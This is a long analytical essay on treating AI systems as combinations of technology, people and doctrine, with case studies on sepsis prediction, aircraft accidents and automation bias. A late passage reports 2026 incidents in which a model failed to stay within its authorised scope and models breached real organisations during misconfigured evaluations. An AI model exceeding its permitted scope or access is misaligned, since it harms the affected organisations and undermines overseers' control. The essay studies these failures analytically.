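# AI systems as technology, people and doctrine: what the combined view changes in safety analysis

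## What the framing says and where it comes from

One school of safety analysis treats an AI system in use as a combination of three things: the machine, the people who operate it, and the doctrine (the purpose, rules and procedures) under which they use it. Researchers call this a socio-technical system, meaning that technology, people and organisational arrangements work together towards a goal and shape one another's behaviour. The view began in British coal mines around 1950, and similar views exist in aviation and nuclear power. It is now common in writing on military AI, where "doctrine" is a familiar term.

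A forklift truck in a warehouse is a simple example. With good brakes, a trained driver and a rule that keeps pedestrians out of the loading aisles, the truck is safe. If the manager drops the rule to save the staff a detour, the truck can run someone over, even with the same driver. If the manager keeps the rule but has an untrained temp drive, loads start falling off the shelves. A mechanic inspecting the truck would find nothing wrong in either case.

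### Three components with blurred borders

Technology covers the model and the software around it, the sensors, the data, and the interface that operators see. In a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, this includes the camera, the model's training images, and the confidence score on the screen.

The people in this framing are those who operate, supervise, integrate and command the system. Their skill, workload and available time all count as part of the component, so an experienced operator at the end of a night shift is, for safety purposes, a different component from the same operator at its start. Integrators are the group outsiders most easily forget. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) use the word for those who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and translate between developers and users. They write that when a system fails, critics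 commonly blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators.

Doctrine is the armed forces' word for their standing guidance on how to fight and how to use their equipment, including manuals, procedures and rules about who may approve what. A hospital's treatment protocol and a company's policy on what staff may paste into a chatbot are civilian equivalents. In a wider sense, doctrine also includes the purpose the guidance serves. Two clinics could run the same triage software under identical written procedures, one to find urgent cases quickly and the other to keep the queue short, and their staff would probably handle borderline patients differently.

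Written doctrine can also give people freedom to act. Mission command, the US Army's approach to command and control, rests on principles such as mutual trust, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative, and leaves subordinates free to act when orders arrive late or incomplete. Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), worries that officers who rely too heavily on algorithmic recommendations will lose that initiative. If he is right, software can weaken a doctrine in practice even when the manual stays the same.

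The components overlap. An interface is technology, yet it determines much of what an operator can know in the time available. A default setting is doctrine built into technology. A developer who decides that an alert appears at 80 per cent confidence, or that a request counts as approved if nobody objects within ten seconds, has made a rule about use, and operators will find it harder to ignore than most manuals. In the Aegis naval combat system, the preset rules for what the machine does automatically, and when, are called "doctrine statements". Training also falls under two components, since the syllabus is doctrine and the skill it produces belongs to people. The scheme still works, but an analyst can move a fault from one component to another by describing it differently, and some disputes over whether an accident was "human error" or "bad design" are about that choice of description.

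### Emergence and compensation

People who adopt this view tend to believe both that safety is a property of the combination of technology, people and doctrine, and that no component can make up for a deficiency in another. These claims need separate evidence.

An emergent property is a property of a whole that cannot be determined by examining each part separately. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions together, and holds that safety emerges only at the level of that whole. The position comes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the engineering field called system safety, as do the terms "loss" and "hazard". A loss is an outcome to avoid, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the surroundings are bad enough. In the warehouse, the loss is a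 crushed foot, and the hazard is a moving truck and a pedestrian in the same aisle. This definition limits attention to states the system should never enter, which designers can then work to remove. A barrier across the aisle would keep trucks and pedestrians apart without requiring designers to predict every mistake a driver might make.

Dobbe's first lesson, also Leveson's, is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A truck that fails to start two mornings a week is unreliable but hurts no one, while one that carries out every command perfectly can still hit a pedestrian whom the rules allowed into the aisle. Dobbe's own example is predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test. If officers then use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already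 over-police, those arrests enter the next round of training data and bring the bias back. Inspecting the model alone would miss this feedback loop. The example describes a mechanism without measuring its effect, but a mechanism is still strong support for the emergence claim. One clear case of the same component producing different outcomes in different settings is enough to show that the component has no fixed level of safety.

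The stronger claim is non-compensation, which means that a better model will not make up for a badly drilled crew, and a good crew will not make up for a bad rule. Emergence does not imply this. A careful driver can compensate for a truck's worn brakes by driving at walking pace, and the resulting safety is still a property of driver and truck together.

A historical case from Müller and colleagues supports this idea less well than it first appears to. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept reusing the same codewords for places. The Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, then read a Japanese signal that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed that Midway was the target of the coming attack. A year later the Japanese transmitted the escort itinerary for Admiral Yamamoto's flight, and the Americans intercepted his plane and shot it down. Müller and colleagues blame poor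 integration, because the users trusted their cryptography too much and had no practice of varying codewords or sending as little as possible. But the technology had also failed, since the Americans could read the traffic, and better habits would have at least partly compensated for that failure by limiting the damage from a broken code.

In its strict form, the claim is that no strength in one component can offset any deficiency in another, and the example of the worn brakes is enough to refute it. A looser and more interesting form is that once one component is deficient enough, further strength in the others helps little. Whether that holds is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from component to component.

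### From the coal face to the armed forces

The Tavistock Institute, a London centre for social research, began working in the coal industry in 1949. Trist (1981) gives a first-hand account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. The newly nationalised mines were adding machinery without a matching rise in productivity, men were leaving in large numbers, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Before mechanisation, small groups had handled the entire cycle of work by themselves. Longwall mining replaced them with large groups in which each man had a single task and supervisors coordinated the work from outside. Then Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on a seam called the Haighmoor, where miners had returned to the old way of working at a higher level of mechanisation. Largely autonomous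 groups swapped roles and shifts with minimal supervision, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high.

Eric Trist and Bamforth published "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting", a study of the conventional longwall method, in 1951. IEEE's overview *Sociotechnical systems* treats it as the founding text of the field. The regional coal board stopped the research at the Haighmoor seam because it did not want to draw attention to the autonomous groups there, fearing the shift in power they would bring.

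Stronger evidence came from Durham, where the Tavistock team later found autonomous groups of 40 to 50 men working the ordinary longwall cycle, which was widely thought impossible. Trist compares one such face with another that had matching conditions, equipment and personnel but organised the work differently. The autonomous group's output was 25 per cent higher at lower cost, and its rates of accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as high. Trist had championed the method for years and was comparing working coal faces rather than running a controlled experiment, so the exact figures deserve caution. But the comparison is close to the evidence required for the emergence claim, because similar men using the same machinery had far fewer accidents when their work was organised differently.

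Early versions of the theory that grew out of these studies used the term "goodness of fit" for the match between the social and the technical system. Trist's colleague Fred Emery recast this as joint optimisation, designing the two together for the performance of the whole. The equipment follows the laws of the natural sciences, whereas the people have purposes, and neither can turn an input into an output without the other. Optimising only one of them therefore makes the whole perform worse than it could.

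Before this, engineers had designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require. They assumed that a firm could compensate for any harm to people, first through better conditions of employment and later through better "human relations". Trist's counterexample is the Glacier Metal Company, where progressive personnel policies did nothing to close the split at the bottom of the hierarchy because the jobs themselves did not change. This is an early observation that compensation can fail, though it concerns alienation, not accidents. Joint optimisation is the milder idea, because it allows that a one-sided change can fall short of the best possible result and still be an improvement.

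Trist's scheme has two parts and puts rules and roles inside the social one. In 1972 Elwyn Edwards made them a separate component in his SHEL model for aviation, whose initials stand for software, hardware, environment and liveware, meaning people. (Frank Hawkins rearranged it into building blocks in 1975, and many writers now spell it SHELL.) "Software" here means the non-physical side of flying, including regulations, standard procedures, checklists, orders, customs and computer programs. It is very nearly doctrine, and a reader who takes it to mean only code will misread the model. SHEL places a person at the centre, and analysts use it to look for mismatches between that person and each other component. It leaves out the interface between hardware and software because that interface doesn't involve a person. This is a gap for AI, since a preset rule inside a machine sits at that interface.

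Nuclear safety specialists use a similar trio of human, technology and organisation. Armed forces' lists grew out of acquiring and fielding equipment. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* applies the American list, DOTMLPF (doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership, personnel and facilities), to the use of AI in military planning. Britain's defence lines of development are a comparable checklist. Such lists help armed forces avoid buying equipment while neglecting the other items.

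Neglecting people and doctrine has caused different problems at different times. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that early laser-guided bombs were technically viable in Vietnam well before their wide use, partly because doctrine adapted slowly. That delay wasted a capability, but a force that fields a technology before its doctrine is ready runs another risk. Colonel Patrick Sullivan writes in the Modern War Journal that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability."

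The trio "technology, people and doctrine" is a common formula, not a named theory, and seems to have no first author. Charles Faint, the journal's editor, uses a version of it in the same issue when he writes that advantage will go to the force that best integrates technology "with people, doctrine, and purpose". He cites nobody for it, as writers do with familiar phrases. Faint is writing about how to win. It is reasonable to go further and say that the combination also decides who is safe, but the support for that has to come from safety research.

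*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) offers one scheme from that side. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence, and the paper sorts its causes into user, technical design and organisational factors. One of its conclusions is that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. The schemes use much the same categories, although where each DOTMLPF item belongs is a matter of judgement.

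| Scheme | Machine | People | Rules and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trist | Technical system | Social system | Within the social system |
| SHEL (which adds the environment) | Hardware | Liveware | "Software" |
| DOTMLPF | Materiel, facilities | Personnel, leadership, training | Doctrine, organisation |
| Dobbe | AI artefacts | Human agents | Institutions |
| Kahn and colleagues | Technical design | User | Organisation |

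### Regan on military AI

The clearest recent statement of the general view is *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) by Mitt Regan, a professor of jurisprudence at Georgetown. Regan begins by criticizing United Nations talks for concentrating on lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and strike targets without human intervention. The most controversial military use of AI, Israel's in Gaza, is instead a decision-support system, in which software generates lists of possible targets and a person formally decides.

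Risk enters such a system in many ways even when a human makes the final choice, so a debate only about whether a human approved the strike overlooks nearly all of them. Regan points to the features a model uses to classify someone as a militant, the confidence level that counts as sufficient, how far conditions on the day differ from the training data, and how well operators can notice the difference. He adds that some observers argue that an order to strike as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible, has left people less able to weigh other information. The features and the data fall under technology, the operators' awareness under people, and the confidence threshold and the order under doctrine.

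Regan instead proposes analysing targeting as a socio-technical system whose elements affect one another through feedback loops. Without any part breaking, operators may informally come to rely on a tool for unintended uses, and the operating environment may drift away from the conditions of training. Changing one element in isolation may then do nothing or make matters worse. The analysis also has to cover the system's whole life, from the decision to develop it through to retirement, because the effects of early design choices can appear years later in combat, as Regan argues they did when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

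In discussing human control, Regan draws on scholars who distinguish technical, socio-technical and governance levels and want people to be active at every level before, during and after deployment. On this account, no single form of human involvement can guarantee control over the entire system. This is a weaker claim than non-compensation because it leaves open how far a strict rule or a strong crew can offset a weak machine. Regan supports it with conceptual arguments and one main accident, but no measurements.

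Regan also offers the scheme as a response to "responsibility gaps", the worry that nobody can be held to account when an AI weapon does harm. Under the scheme, accountability can be distributed over the many people who act at different points. But three levels and three phases make nine places where someone could have acted, and a duty spread over nine places easily becomes nobody's. Concentrating accountability has also gone wrong. Dobbe, drawing on earlier critics of human oversight, describes frontline operators who take the blame for system failures over which they had little or no control. Distributing accountability would protect those operators only if the organisation has decided beforehand who answers for the threshold, who for the training and who for the order.

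## Technology: what testing the machine alone can show

Most AI testing covers only the model, much as a mechanic's inspection of a forklift covers the machine but not the aisle rules. Developers run a model on a fixed set of inputs, compare its outputs with the answers they want, and publish a score. These component tests are easy to repeat and can expose a bad model before anyone gets hurt. But each score holds only for the inputs, users and purpose the testers had in mind, and people who quote the score usually leave those out.

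### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It is a poor guide when one kind of case is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99 per cent accurate. Testers therefore prefer to report sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of other cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a case. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

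The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in medical papers) summarises a model's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not show which threshold a hospital will choose, how many alerts the nurses will get, or how they will respond to them.

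Robustness tests measure how far performance falls when testers disturb the inputs, for instance by adding glare to a camera image. They cover only the disturbances the testers thought of. Developers of language models also report refusal rates, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides language-model tests into tests of capability (what a model can do) and tests of propensity (how it tends to behave), and criticises both for leaving out who the user is and what they want. As a result, benchmark scores often do not predict how a deployed system performs.

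*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests a model on each scenario twice, the second time with an added update that changes which action is best. A model that sticks to its original action is following a fixed rule and ignoring the situation. An ordinary safety benchmark includes only the first version of each scenario, so that model could get full marks on it.

The harm an action causes also depends on the setting. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but more dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance.

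Scores also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which developers keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. The organisation using the system does not control some of these updates, so it may be relying on a score for a model it no longer has.

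### The same classifier with common and rare targets

Suppose a program looks for military trucks in drone images. It flags 90 per cent of the images that contain a truck and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't. Testers have confirmed both rates, which never change. An army uses the program first over an enemy supply route, where one image in five shows a truck, and then over farmland, where one in a thousand does.

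| | Supply route | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Images with a truck | 2,000 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 1,800 | 9 |
| False alerts | 400 | about 500 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 18% | 98% |

In general, the share of alerts that are false is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*], where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-positive rate (one minus the specificity) and *p* is the share of images that contain a truck.

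An alert multiplies the odds that a truck is present by *s*/*f*, which is 18 here. The odds over the supply route start at 1 to 4 and rise to 4.5 to 1. Over the farmland they start at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 55. The engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent for even half of the farmland alerts to be right.

The AUC would be the same in both places because it does not depend on how common trucks are. An officer who saw only that figure would have no warning of the change. How much the change matters depends on doctrine. If each alert sends a second drone for a closer look, the army wastes about 500 flights. If the rules allow a crew to fire on an alert, nearly every strike hits something that isn't a military truck.

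Assuming fixed error rates is a simplification that favors the machine. Farmland has tractors, which look more like trucks than most things on a supply route do, so the false-positive rate would probably rise there too. Hospital data show that error rates vary from place to place.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

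Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. MedCity News (2021) misreported this as the model classifying patients correctly 63 per cent of the time. An AUC of 0.63 means that, in 63 per cent of pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher.

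Patient Safety Solutions reports that the study found a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent, and that sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of hospitalisations. With those numbers, the formula above implies that about 13 per cent of alerts were right. The researchers observed 12 per cent, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. At a hospital where only 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, the same error rates would make about 4 per cent of alerts right. The Michigan model also caught only 7 per cent of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed, according to MedCity News, and these are the patients an early warning is meant to help.

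In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the two AUCs differed. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the developers had built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

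Epic's model did worse in a new hospital, as the usual account says, but much of the drop seems to come from measuring something different. Epic's number was a fair measure of how well the score agreed with what doctors went on to do, while a hospital buying an early-warning tool wants to know how well it works for patients whose doctors haven't noticed anything yet. The technology is still partly at fault, because a model built around doctors' existing suspicions is poorly suited to early warning.

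Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in 227,091 encounters across four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, and it beat the old model at every site. Better engineering and local data fixed much of the problem, but performance still varied between sites. For comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

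| Site | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score needed | Specificity | Alerts that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 0.92 |

Michigan's alerts were less trustworthy than Cleveland's, because the model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4 per cent at Cleveland. If the error rates had been the same at both sites, Michigan's alerts would have been more trustworthy, since sepsis was more than twice as common there. The researchers think that large specialist centres have sicker and more complicated patients, and that sepsis which begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have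 caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. However, each site had tuned its own copy of the model, so these differences can't all be attributed to the patients.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, removed that uncertainty by keeping both the model and the patients fixed. They took 198,494 encounters at one Massachusetts hospital group and scored the model's second version against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 with the definition used for public-health surveillance, 0.89 with the one used in research and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality measure. None of the definitions is wrong, since they serve different purposes, but the choice of definition alone changed the AUC by up to 0.09.

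The mix of patients also affects the measured AUC. With the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 overall to 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Sepsis was very rare in these visits, so they probably gave the model many easy comparisons.

A model's test result can change depending on whether evaluators count patients or predictions. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 counting every prediction separately. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse looking at a single score.

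The problem extends beyond Epic's sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several of the company's first-generation prediction tools and found AUCs that were lower and more variable than Epic's own figures. All of these numbers measure only how well the tools predict. The four-site study was not designed to test whether fewer patients died, so even Cleveland's 0.92 doesn't show whether the model made patients safer.

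### From the tanker to the 737 MAX

When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in an existing military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in key ways in the MAX, and nobody told pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give this account in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on earlier work by Herkert and others, and blame business pressure for suppressing many safety activities.

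The tanker's record was valid evidence, but about a different combination of machine, crew and procedures. To apply it to the new combination, Boeing needed to show that nothing relevant had changed or that the changes did no harm. The pilots could not compensate for differences they didn't know about. Patriot's inherited engagement logic, discussed later with the 2003 shootdowns, raises a similar difficulty about relying on an earlier record.

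The MAX is good evidence that a safety record may not transfer, but weaker evidence that sound parts can combine into an unsafe whole. A subsystem that behaves differently in a new aircraft can be a technical fault as well as a failure of communication, and Kroll and colleagues list the case under bad incentives.

### Accidents without a broken part

System-safety researchers do make that stronger claim. A cold store might have a door that closes after ten seconds and a forklift that brakes whenever something moves in front of it. If the door starts to close as the forklift drives through, the forklift stops in the doorway and the door comes down on the driver. Both worked as specified, so an engineer who tested each against its specification would pass both.

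Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers repeatedly overlook this possibility. Engineers verify a component by checking that they built it to its specification, and validate it by checking that they specified the right thing. Both checks depend on anticipated conditions, and neither generally shows how the whole system will behave in use. Scores for fairness, robustness or alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) also measure components. Kroll and colleagues consider these scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety, even when the component is a huge general-purpose model.

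Kroll and colleagues' main historical example is Chernobyl. By their account, the operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and the investigation found no specific component failure. The disaster came from interactions between parts that worked as their designers had imagined. The example is contestable, because engineers had made seemingly insignificant changes to the control rods and kept inadequate records of them, and other accounts, as the paper acknowledges, put much of the blame on the operators. A mid-air collision that the paper mentions more briefly is a better example. The central question there was whether pilots must obey an automated warning about nearby traffic or may follow a controller who contradicts it. If the rules leave that open, a warning device can work perfectly and still fail to prevent a crash.

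Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the same reasoning to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published that year. The report's glossary defines safety as a property of avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, without including the user. Dobbe objects that this reduces safety to reliability, and he gives two more examples to support his earlier point that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Face recognition that works flawlessly can help malicious people persecute a group. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

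Kroll and colleagues call good component scores necessary, which is in some tension with the claim that high reliability isn't. The weather example suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. A component need not be very reliable, as long as the people who design around it know roughly how unreliable it is and in which conditions. Airlines can plan for bad forecasts because they know bad forecasts happen. On this reading, a component test is an input to the design of the whole system, and a low score can be as useful as a high one.

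Part of the dispute is about what "safety" means. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) keep the engineering sense, which is preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. They complain that AI developers have blurred it with alignment and capability. Engineers also need a limit on acceptable harm. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. To compare a model's refusal rate with such a limit, analysts must first specify who will use the model, how often and for what.

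A model may also lack the information it needs to recognise deliberate misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), using the example of phishing emails. A phishing email tells its reader to click on a link before an urgent deadline. The text need not be malicious, because the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. Only a model that refused to write any emails would refuse all phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the defences in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already acknowledged that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that developers can't see.

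Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than the title suggests. They are writing mainly about misuse, and think the argument applies to many other failures, including accidents, "though less strongly". They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used and which a model should always refuse to produce.

### When the fault lies mostly in the model

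A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede most of it. A better argument for model-centred safety is that component tests give stronger grounds for rejecting a machine than for accepting one. Perhaps no forklift is safe in every warehouse, but one whose throttle sticks open at random is dangerous in almost all of them, and can be rejected without knowing a particular warehouse's rules. Similarly, some models may be unsafe almost anywhere, even if Dobbe is right that no model is safe in isolation.

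The case for testing the machine alone gets stronger as supervision gets weaker. In most of the examples so far, a person or a procedure can stop the machine's output from causing harm. Much of that protection disappears when a model works as an agent, running programs and sending messages for hours with nobody watching. Suppose it attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000. If reviewers stop nine attempts in ten, harm follows in one task out of 100,000. If there are no reviewers and every attempt succeeds, the rate of harm equals the rate of attempts. The system's safety then depends mostly on how the model tends to behave.

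Autonomy also weakens the argument about missing information. A model asked for a single email has no access to the page behind the link, but an agent told to run the entire campaign has to build that page, so it has much more evidence on which to base a refusal if its developers have trained it to refuse. Scale matters too. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* observes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same software flaw. A hospital can adjust its own alert threshold, but usually only the developer can remove a flaw that thousands of customers share.

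Kroll and colleagues dismiss questions about risk "from AI" as a distraction from how risk arises in real systems, but the accidents they cite don't justify going that far. Reactors, aircraft and banks could not choose new courses of action to pursue a goal, so their history is a limited guide to machines that can.

Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that a model is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out such an argument for an AI that only makes predictions and has no stake in what follows from them. The argument covers harm from hidden goals in the predictor. It leaves open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact, and it treats deliberate engineering of the training data to steer the results towards harm as a separate concern. It also requires explicit, audited criteria for choices about the software around the predictor,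 so part of the safety still comes from rules about use.

Two incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 show how hard it can be to say where a fault lies. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that the fault lay in the model. The test did involve a rule, since people set the scope, but a model that tends to exceed whatever limits people set would do so in nearly any deployment. Withholding it was like scrapping the forklift with the sticking throttle, and a test of the component alone was enough to justify that.

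In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the initial fault appears to lie with people and procedures. The company disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. On that account, a correct configuration would have kept the models away from real targets. But the same mistake might have harmed nobody with a less capable model, or with one that stopped on detecting that its target was real.

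Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a developer has an interest in whether the public blames the model or the configuration. An outside investigator would want to run the same model in a correctly configured test, and a different model in the faulty one, to see which change stops the breaches.

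## People: when operators catch the machine's errors and when they do not

Organisations often respond to an imperfect machine by putting a person in charge of it. A van driver, for example, is in charge of a satnav that may plot a route under a low bridge. To correct it, the driver has to notice where the route leads, doubt it, know the van's height, have time to brake, have the firm's permission to leave the planned route, and then turn off. If any one of these fails, the van hits the bridge.

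### Six steps to a correction

Operators find a machine's errors hardest to notice when it raises no alarm. Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver assumes a route has no low bridges because the satnav had not warned of any. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice, as when a driver reads a bridge's height sign but drives on because the satnav points that way.

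*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research on both kinds of error for the nuclear industry. Some of that research comes from aviation, where more automation improved flying and reduced pilots' workload, but pilots also paid less attention to their main instruments.

People who look at the output may still fail to doubt it. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots followed automated recommendations that contradicted their earlier assessments. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. In their 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues give an example from outside AI, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British post offices. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than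 that the software was wrong.

Doubting a machine's advice does little good unless the operator has another source of information to check it against. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked members of the public to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features of their shape. In the harder rounds the researchers hid one feature completely, so participants couldn't check the advice by looking at the picture. An analyst who knows only the model's label for a building can't check that label either.

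The time available to check a machine's answer ranges from seconds in missile defence to years in nuclear licensing. Stein thinks slow work reduces the pressure to accept the answer but creates other risks. Reviewers get used to outputs that are nearly always right, and each may assume a colleague has checked them. In one set of experiments, teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

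Organisations sometimes deliberately withhold authority from operators. US Navy F/A-18 pilots are instructed to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible for the aircraft and has to monitor the launch closely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that human control is not always safer.

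The last step, acting, can fail even when a crew knows that the machine has stopped working. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The crew then made the wrong decisions for the manual recovery the aircraft needed. Stein warns against attributing the crash to automation bias alone, but thinks it shows how fragile skills can become when pilots rely on automation.

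### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators are likely to fail both at noticing the machine's errors and at acting on them. Designers automate a job because they consider its operators unreliable, and they automate the parts they know how to specify. The operators are left with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

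People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. To take over when the machine fails, operators need manual skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, and they get both from doing the work the machine now does. The machine is also likely to fail in unusual conditions, when the job is hardest. Operators of a more reliable machine have fewer failures to practise on, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

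Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer sees about five errors a day. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the reviewer sees about one every ten working days, and is probably paying less attention by then. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a supporting review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate machine may still be safer overall, because it makes so few errors.

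### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran their aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

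They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because such people would know enough to feel confident but too little to recognise its limits. The results fitted this prediction. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most.

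These figures measure reliance, which isn't always a mistake, so the curve is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much. Because some of the advice was right, a participant who changed an answer might have been correcting an error. Participants also got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little basis for rejecting the advice.

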